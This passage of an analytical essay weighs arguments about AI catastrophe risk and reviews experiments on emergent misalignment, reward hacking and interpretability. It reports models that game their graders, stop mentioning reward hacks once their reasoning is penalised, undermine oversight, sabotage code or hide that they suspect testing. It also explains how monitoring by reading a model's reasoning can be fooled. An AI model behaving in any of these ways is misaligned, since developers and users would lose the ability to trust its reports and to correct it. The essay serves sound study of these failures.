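MIRI's essay doubts that people could disconnect AI once they depended on it. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week. In 1931 the US government considered switching off the nation's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the government instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute. Disconnecting AI that ran much of the economy would be far harder, especially if experts disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

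The Edison story is a weak test because nobody was in danger and the only benefit was symbolic. The writer admits that a real threat would motivate people more, but expects opponents of a shutdown to call the threat exaggerated or invented. Governments are unlikely to act together against a danger that many of their citizens don't believe in.

The essay is about superintelligence, and part of its argument depends on that. A superintelligence could make plans that nobody could follow and eventually take the resources it had been lent, while human-level AI would be easier to check. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only AI that is good and cheap enough to replace most workers, so human-level AI might be enough for the danger they describe.

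Losing economic importance may not mean losing power. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful voters. A country could tax the companies that own AI and share the money among its citizens, who could still choose their government. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people's votes count in societies where rulers still need other people to cooperate, including the police and the army. There has not yet been a society whose rulers needed almost nobody's cooperation.

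Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions to AI is a catastrophe only if people lose every realistic way of getting their influence back. A country that delegates many decisions to AI gives up little control if it can replace its AI suppliers and still has officials who know how to work without them. This suggests testing any handover by checking whether somebody has recently tried to reverse it and succeeded.

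### Smaller harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, AI causes many lesser harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Each weakens institutions a little, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse.

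Karnofsky is a useful critic here because he shares the worry about AI without superintelligence. He takes unemployment and propaganda seriously, but points out that civilisation has come through world wars and enormous changes in how people live without seeming to come very close to collapse. He would probably still be working on poverty if he expected only lesser harms from AI.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. If a society suffers $\lambda$ serious shocks a year and takes $T$ years to recover from each, then in the long run the average number it is dealing with at once is

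$$L=\lambda T$$

If a society suffers one shock every two years and takes a year to recover from each, $L$ is a half, so it often has no crisis to deal with. If it suffers three shocks a year and takes two years to recover from each, $L$ is six, meaning it faces six crises at once on average. AI could increase $\lambda$ by making attacks easier. It could also increase $T$, because the same engineers and officials have to handle every crisis, although AI could reduce $T$ by helping them. Kasirzadeh's route to catastrophe requires AI to push $L$ up for a long time while societies fail to respond.

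Shared systems could also make shocks larger. Suppose ten banks each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in $10^{20}$. If all the banks use the same model, that chance could be as high as 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki mention this kind of shared error as a danger that doesn't require AI to surpass people at everything. The PHP emergency was a mild example from ordinary software, in which many unrelated organisations had the same flaw on the same day.

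#### Most recorded harm is recoverable

So far, societies have recovered from nearly all the recorded harm to which AI has contributed. Companies, for example, restore their data and reopen their websites. Anyone who predicts a permanent disaster has to explain what would be different next time, and can't do that by listing more ordinary incidents.

Not all four routes predict many visible disasters before a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's does, so if society kept repairing the damage quickly, that would be good evidence against it. A gradual handover might look like steady success, with rising profits and better hospitals, until people tried to change course. A single group with a new biological weapon might give almost no warning, even if companies had coped well with cyberattacks.

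The record is also short. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If the chance of AI causing a catastrophe had been 5% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one in all four would have been $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising even if the danger were very large, and for most of that time people had much weaker systems than they have now.

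## The view that current methods are safer than the alternatives

Some people who take the danger of powerful AI seriously think it is lucky that developers arrived at current methods. Nobody invented LLMs to make AI safe, but these models learn from human writing, follow instructions in ordinary language and write out some of their reasoning, and their developers can inspect and retrain them.

The best-known arguments for this view date from 2023. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which affects several of the arguments' premises.

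### Agents that plan in English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that people are much less likely to lose control of an AI that keeps its goals and plans in English. They mean language agents, in which an ordinary program stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. The program uses an LLM to summarise what the agent observes, pick out relevant memories and write a plan.

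Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

On this view, the danger depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals. Traditional reinforcement learning makes this hard, partly because a score can reward the wrong thing. Researchers tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good score. One that learned to open chests in a world with few keys kept collecting keys even when it had far more than it needed. When such a system does something odd, its developers often can't find out why.

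The next premise is that language agents largely avoid these problems. Users can ask for the red bricks to go on top of the blue ones, and an LLM recognizes that flipping a brick over doesn't count, and that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. Anyone can read the file to see what the agent is trying to do, and a weaker AI could check the file automatically.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect powerful AI to take the form of language agents, because these plan better than rival systems, are easier to use and give reasons that customers can understand.

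To show how much this might matter, they revise a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the route from human-level AI to catastrophe into four steps. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Modest revision | Large revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that doesn't seek power is much harder than building similar AI that might | 40% | 20% | 4% |
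| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They take control from humanity permanently | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

The two revisions differ by a factor of nearly 40, so they are illustrations more than measurements. They also share an assumption, which is that the sentences in the file really govern what the agent does. Suppose someone is 80% confident of this, and uses the large revision if it is true and Carlsmith's figure if it is false:

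$$0.8\times 0.05\%+0.2\times 10\%\approx 2\%$$

Nearly all of that 2% comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

This view could be false because the agent's goal is written in a file, but the tendency to pursue it is in the LLM's weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future "GPT-10" that has developed its own goals and, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, writes a plan that secretly advances those goals. They think an LLM would find this difficult because nobody tells it that its answers are directing an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

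The point about memory still partly holds, but the LLM's ignorance of what its answers do is no longer a good safeguard. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents, as K2's makers did, and this training gives a model every opportunity to learn the effects of its answers. It also brings back the problem of scores that reward the wrong thing. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face cheated on its test even though it could read English well.

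Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right about the form AI would take. Today's agents are LLMs with tools, and people instruct them in ordinary language. But a reader of the version they posted on a forum had already asked about attacks on the underlying model. Paul Christiano, who had worked on a similar design, worried about such attacks, and his proposed solutions required a lot of resources.

A critic named Yum raises a different objection, that AI which is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies that the paper's central claim is about people losing control of AI. This is fair, but it means that language agents do nothing to resolve Nielsen's worry about murderous users.

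### Easier to control than people

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a broader case in *AI is easy to control*, a late 2023 essay in which they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope had just won a $50,000 prize for an essay arguing against the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable and abandon human values, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

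Belrose and Pope compare training AI with raising children. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, choose everything it sees, test it in thousands of invented situations and reset its memory after each one. Belrose and Pope reason that if crude methods work fairly well on people, much better ones should work on AI.

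Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains produce social instincts, thinks this overstates parents' influence. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he says that children become kind mainly because evolution gave them a desire to fit in and be liked. If so, we can learn little from the success of human upbringing about a network that lacks this desire.

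*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out that having access to the weights is also different from understanding them. Byrnes thinks it could take decades to explain properly why an LLM reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana". But developers can perform gradient descent on an LLM, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain, so they have a kind of control that biologists lack.

Belrose and Pope claim that this control works even when nobody understands the network. If an AI is secretly planning to kill its developers, they say, gradient descent will take apart the circuits behind the plot and reuse them to improve performance.

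This depends on whether the plot affects the score. Gradient descent changes a weight only when a tiny change to it would alter the loss $L$. If a weight $w_j$ matters only to a plot that never influences an answer during training, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=0$$

and gradient descent by itself leaves the weight alone. Weights in a real network usually do several jobs, so a plot that served no purpose in training might well wear away. But the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear behave well in training because they are plotting. In such a system the plot helps to earn the high score, and gradient descent would preserve it.

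Byrnes adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replies that there is no reason to expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire, so the example is weak evidence about gradient descent.

Byrnes would put the risk above 1% even if the technical problem had an easy solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Somebody who wants to win a war or get rich may deliberately build an AI that pursues that aim relentlessly, and somebody else will do it out of curiosity. Belrose said that the 1% estimate excludes misuse, and that good AI systems should be able to restrain bad ones, much as decent people have mostly restrained violent ones. That would be harder if attack is easier than defence, as currently seems to be the case in computer security.

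A more cautious version of the hopeful view persists. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes its author becoming less worried over about five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them. But its guess is that only 10% to 20% of the necessary work is done, and on its timelines the rest won't be finished before superintelligence arrives.

### Why a dead end could be bad news

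Byrnes's main objection to Belrose and Pope was that their evidence came from LLMs and might not apply to whatever replaces LLMs. Belrose replied that the arguments hold for almost any AI whose developers can adjust its weights directly. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes explains why he disagrees. He accepts that the LLMs of the time were mostly nice and probably weren't hiding murderous plans. He still expects disaster unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough in safety, because he thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence but a more dangerous kind of AI will.

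He calls it brain-like AI. Like human brains, it would plan with a model of the world, learn from reward and keep learning as it works. LeCun and Sutton each want some of these features for their own reasons. Byrnes thinks such a system would be more like MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, than like ChatGPT.

#### Where the aims come from

When an LLM does something skilful, Byrnes says, the explanation is 99% that a person would have written something similar in that situation. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and later training raises it to 30%. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each doubles the chance of success:

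$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}}\approx 156\qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}}\approx 8$$

On these numbers, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. But doublings may be a poor guide to where a model's aims come from, because the training that supplies the other 5% could still determine those aims.

Unlike a pretrained network, a brain-like learner would not imitate people automatically. Byrnes imagines watching a man queue for ice cream. You learn what happens to people who join the queue, but that gives you no reason to join unless you already want ice cream. Most people would also feel something about the man, or some urge to do as others do, because they have social instincts. A machine without those instincts could learn a great deal about people and use it only to exploit them.

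Its desires would come instead from its reward function, which is code that programmers have to write. Such code has a bad record. For example, a program that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it would never lose. LeCun regards an objective written by designers as a safety feature, whereas Byrnes says nobody knows what to write. Byrnes thinks training a second network to recognise good behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because its judgements can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught".

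Byrnes is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because programmers will be able to choose a machine's drives directly, whereas evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly, by selecting genes that built their drives. He suspects the human drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of code at most, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

#### Little computing power and little warning

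Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to need very little computing power. The human cortex is made of roughly the same circuit repeated many times, and its design has to fit in the genome, yet people used it to invent farming and rockets. He therefore thinks a fairly simple and much more efficient learning method exists, and that someone will probably find it in 5 to 25 years.

His guess is that training would take a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so this would be $2\times10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips can each do about $10^{15}$ operations a second:

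$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10\times10^{15}\ \text{per second}}=2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 23\ \text{days}$$

Tens of thousands of people could afford that, so a government that watched only the giant data centres might miss the project that mattered. Byrnes thinks that once the method did anything impressive, it would be at most about two years from superintelligence. A system that had reached human level by learning on its own could probably keep improving, whereas an LLM gets human knowledge easily by imitation and may then struggle to go further.

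If he is right, people who call LLMs a dead end have less reason to relax. Suppose a superintelligence built from LLMs would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a brain-like one a 50% chance. Someone who is 80% sure that superintelligence will come from LLMs should then put the risk of catastrophe, if superintelligence is built, at 18%, while someone who is only 20% sure should put it at 42%. But the sceptic may also expect superintelligence to arrive later, which would help if people used the extra years to prepare.

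These arguments are untested, since nobody has built a brain-like system of this kind. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, more than 100 times the memory of ten H100s. Nobody knows how many of those connections an efficient program would have to reproduce, so the objection makes Byrnes's estimate doubtful but doesn't refute it.

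Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, questions how sudden the change would be. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says weaker versions of a new method would come before the full one, and developers would probably build LLMs into it. He also expects many safety techniques to carry over, such as training on human feedback and ways of reading a network's internal activity. If so, experience with LLMs would be useful preparation.

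Events in 2026 count against part of Byrnes's forecast. He expected LLMs to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming tool. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is more than that, so LLMs may go further than he thought.

### More reinforcement learning, fewer advantages

Byrnes denies that companies should therefore hurry to build superintelligence from LLMs before someone finds a more dangerous method. LLMs capable of superintelligence might invent that method themselves. More importantly, he thinks developers could make LLMs that capable only by using much more reinforcement learning and letting the weights keep changing after release, which would remove what makes LLMs safe.

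He pictures a model's possible behaviours as a mixture. Some are nice and stay nice, some are nice only until betrayal would pay, and some are incoherent. Human writing contains far more real kindness than elaborate treachery, so pretraining gives a favourable mixture. Feedback from people then removes the incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks is different, because it rewards success by whatever means. If $R$ is the ratio of treacherous to truly nice behaviour, a round of training changes it like this:

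$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}\times\frac{\text{success rate of treacherous behaviour}}{\text{success rate of nice behaviour}}$$

A small advantage compounds over training. If treachery succeeds just 1% more often than honest work, 500 rounds multiply the ratio of treacherous to honest behavior by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. But by the same formula, training will make cheating rarer if developers catch it often enough that it scores worse than honest work. Byrnes accepts that better training tasks would help, though he doubts that developers can remove the problem entirely.

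Nobody knows how far this has gone in the leading models. In 2025 Byrnes relied partly on reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than the previous generation. Those reports are suggestive, but they are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

#### Readable does not mean honest

The other argument for this view is that people can read what an LLM is thinking. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that the user thought it was B. The models sometimes produced reasoning that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. This didn't trouble Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because GPT-4 passed when they tried similar questions and because they thought nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. But today's agents read web pages and emails written by strangers,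 so biased prompts are hard to avoid.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. When a Google training run accidentally penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts, the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them.

Written reasoning is still better than none. A model can do only so many steps in sequence for each token, so it has to write something down to complete a long calculation, and it might have to do the same to work out an elaborate plot. But scoring a model on correct answers doesn't give it a reason to write in a way that people can follow. Developers who want to keep the reasoning readable may have to protect it deliberately, even when a less readable model would be faster.

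### Three designs compared

| | LLM trained mainly by imitation | LLM trained mostly by reinforcement learning | Brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of aims | Human writing, adjusted by feedback | Whatever earned high scores, starting from human writing | A reward function that programmers write |
| Readability | Reasoning in ordinary language, though not always honest | Reasoning in words that may become misleading or hard to follow | Plans in internal states that need not involve words |
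| Speed of improvement | Likely to slow near the limits of human knowledge | Can pass human level where a program can check the answer | Learns continuously, and in Byrnes's view could reach superintelligence within two years of first looking impressive |

The case for current methods is strongest for the imitation-trained LLM, which is roughly what Belrose and Pope were considering in 2023. That design is also the least likely to become superintelligent. The brain-like learner looks least safe, but it exists only in theory, and its makers might discover safety features that nobody has thought of.

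Today's models fall somewhere between the two kinds of LLM. K2's makers used most of their computing power for pretraining, so imitation probably still accounts for most of what the model does. The companies with the most capable models don't publish enough for outsiders to work out the balance in theirs.

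## Evidence on whether current training produces aims nobody chose

Researchers can train smaller open models and study the results, and the leading companies publish some experiments. These experiments can test part of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce the wrong goals, and Belrose and Pope, who expect it to work well.

A single bad answer is weak evidence of an unwanted aim, since any program can make a mistake. An aim should affect what a model does in many situations, including ones its training never covered. The most useful experiments therefore train a model on one narrow task and then test how it behaves in other situations.

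### A lesson in bad code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and trained them further on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security hole that the user was not warned about. When they then asked the models about other subjects, some of the answers were vicious, such as that AI should enslave people. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to one set of questions about 20% of the time, though it had given none before the extra training. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers.

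Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two versions have nearly the same text but imply different intent. So the models had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would put a security flaw in someone's program without telling them.

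One explanation is that pretraining trains a network to predict text by and about all sorts of people, including liars and fictional villains. The network could fit the examples of insecure code by learning each coding trick separately, but shifting towards one of the characters it can already imitate may be easier.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for these characters inside four open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. When the team artificially strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned.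 Adjusting features in the misaligned models made the models' behaviour almost normal again.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar test. Its researchers found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions existed before the bad training began. If $h$ is the list of numbers that describes the activity at some point in the network, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this set, the researchers could remove the shared part by computing

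$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

When they did this throughout the extra training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to a model that had received no bad training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after the extra training did not remove the disposition, so intervening during training worked better.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origins of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on software-generated questions and answers based on the same content did. Misalignment seems to require training the model to answer as a villain. This should reassure developers, who can't remove every villain from the web but have more control over how they train a model to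 answer.

The experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares's important point that training can produce traits nobody selected for. Betley and colleagues selected only for insecure code, but the model also became hostile towards people. However, Barnett and colleagues seem right that such failures are thoroughly human, since the hostility apparently came from characters in human writing. Narrow training can also have good effects beyond its target. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, cites earlier work in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated facts.

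The percentages don't estimate how often a normal model would misbehave, because researchers deliberately chose the bad data and the rates depend heavily on which questions they ask. Most of the evidence also consists of what models say. A model that praises tyranny in a fifth of its answers and behaves normally in the rest is very different from one that steadily works towards tyranny.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

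Developers don't usually train models on deliberately bad answers, but they do use reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour by accident. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether such accidents could have the same broad effect.

Researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One way is to make a program stop early and report success, so that a test that never ran appears to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where a model could cheat.

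The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and to reason about harmful goals, neither of which had earned it any reward. In some tests it also tried to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This fits poorly with Belrose and Pope's claim that gradient descent will remove unwanted tendencies, since here it removed them only in the sort of situation where they lowered the model's score.

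When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles the security-course version of Betley's experiment, because both kept the behaviour the same but changed the context to make it acceptable.

This study is closer to normal practice than Betley's, but it is still somewhat artificial, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked environments with loopholes. Models can find loopholes without that help. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit flaws in all four scenarios the researchers set up, though nobody had told them to cheat. In an older study, Anthropic put models through a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious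 cheating. At the end, the models could alter the code that computed their own reward, but they did so far less than 1% of the time. So small-scale cheating can lead to more serious cheating, but in that experiment it rarely led to the most serious kind.

#### Do models come to want the score?

A model that cheats may have picked up a few bad habits, or it may have acquired a general aim of scoring well with whatever grades it. A general aim would be more worrying because it could affect the model's behavior in unfamiliar situations. High training scores are consistent with either.

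In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found a way to separate the possibilities. They took copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained each on invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as the user. If the documents say that the grader prefers long answers and the user prefers short ones, a model whose main aim is to please its grader should start writing longer answers.

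vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't turn every model into one that pursues its grader's approval, though Olmo 3 is a smaller model than the leading ones and its makers may have given it less of this training.

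Byrnes argued that if treachery scores even slightly better than honest work, training will make it more common. Researchers can measure whether it does score better. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for this, which calculates how much each training pressure contributed to a change in how common a trait is. If the framework works on the largest models, developers could find out which training tasks lead a model to cheat and remove those tasks.

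### A penalty that concealed the cheating

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The run provided quantitative evidence on MIRI's worry that such penalties only hide bad reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words related to reward hacking fell by 61% during training. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

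If the signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown by a quarter.

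When Google hid the model's reasoning from the grader in a similar run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google studied only a small run that was not part of any production model, so a larger model might respond more or less strongly. But nobody designed the run to produce this result, and developers could easily make the same mistake again.

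### Evidence that developers can reduce the failures

The finished Gemini 4 Argon behaved better than that small run might suggest. Dragan and Popa report that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how many tests Google ran. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is $(1-p)^n$. This is still 5% when

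$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 clean tests would leave room for a model that misbehaves about once in every hundred similar situations. That is much better than having no idea, but a company that runs millions of agents would want stronger evidence.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents in constructed situations. Researchers who look for bad behaviour tend to publish the cases in which they find it, so we can't infer from case studies like these how common it is.

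Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* allows a fairer comparison, because the company gives every model the same tests. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios, each with variants that the company runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

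OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A later Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. These companies use current methods in the broad sense, so the methods alone can't explain the differences. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over how often their models cheat. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cheats in a million tasks, if real tasks tempted models to cheat as often as Gray Swan's did.

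#### AI systems that repair other AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could do some of the work of fixing such failures. They used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the small model for about half an hour at a time, and shared results on a forum.

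For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents needed methods that worked on every test. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable.

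The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. For deception, Anthropic says the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and people achieved 20%.

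Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly reflects luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so developers can afford to let agents make many more attempts.

This is good evidence against the idea that misbehaviour is too deeply ingrained for training to correct, but it only covers failures that researchers already know how to measure. The main target models have at most about 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues also had some success with a model with 72 billion, but Kimi K3 is nearly 40 times that size. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training.

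A harder task is deciding whether a powerful new model is safe when no test can settle the question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing this research could convince people that a badly misaligned system was safe, even without trying to mislead anyone. Human reviewers who can't judge the work well could miss the agents' mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this danger, so their success doesn't show that anyone has overcome it.

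### How far researchers can see inside

If people could read a model's aims directly, they would have less need to infer them from behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of neural networks, spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and work out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now prioritises work that could help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

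A less ambitious approach is to translate a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study. They train one copy, $V$, to describe a piece of internal activity $h$ in words, and the other, $R$, to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training reduces the error

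$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the activity harder to reconstruct, so the method should favour informative descriptions.

The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "the user is angry" stands for something else. For this reason, the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. When they studied Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

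Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor models in everyday use, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. They are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that people could supervise AI by reading its plans therefore seems less realistic than it did in 2023.

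MIRI's complaint that nobody can inspect a model's goals is still broadly correct. Researchers can sometimes detect a particular thought, or find a feature that makes a model behave like a villain, but they can't list everything a model is disposed to pursue and be confident that the list is complete.

### Are these failures distinctive?

Some reward hacking begins with an ordinary software bug. If a program checks answers badly, a model can learn to exploit it. An engineer can repair the checker, but by then the model may have learned more than that one trick. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code, for example, made it hostile on unrelated subjects. A rounding error in a payroll program would not spread to unrelated behavior in this way.

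Older reinforcement-learning systems, such as the one that kept collecting keys it didn't need, resemble current models more closely. Højmark and colleagues mention another, which researchers rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody chose that aim, and the system acquired it without any pretraining on human text.

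*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of simple safety tests from 2017, made for older systems, to agents based on LLMs. The agents also failed, and further reinforcement learning did not correct them. The paper concludes that such failures come from training capable models on an imperfect substitute for what people want. If so, reward hacking is a danger of reinforcement learning in general, and a laboratory that replaced LLMs with a system that learned entirely from rewards would still face it.

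LLMs add new dangers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) stresses that they can reason about how people evaluate them. They also know about villains, fraud and sabotage from human writing, so a little training in dishonesty on one subject can affect how they behave on others. The coin-seeking agent knew only how to run and jump, so it could not reason about its evaluation and had no comparable knowledge through which a bad lesson could spread.

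But this knowledge also gives developers an unusual remedy, called inoculation prompting. They can change what a model learns from cheating by adding a sentence to its instructions that says cheating is acceptable in that particular task. This would not have worked on the coin-seeking agent, which could not understand instructions.

### From present models to more capable ones

Experiments on present models are most informative about how training works. If developers build a far more capable system with the same methods, different aims that produce the same behaviour in training will still receive the same score, and training on a narrow task could still change the system's behaviour broadly. The frequency of these problems is much harder to predict, because a more capable model will find more loopholes but will also better understand what its developers meant.

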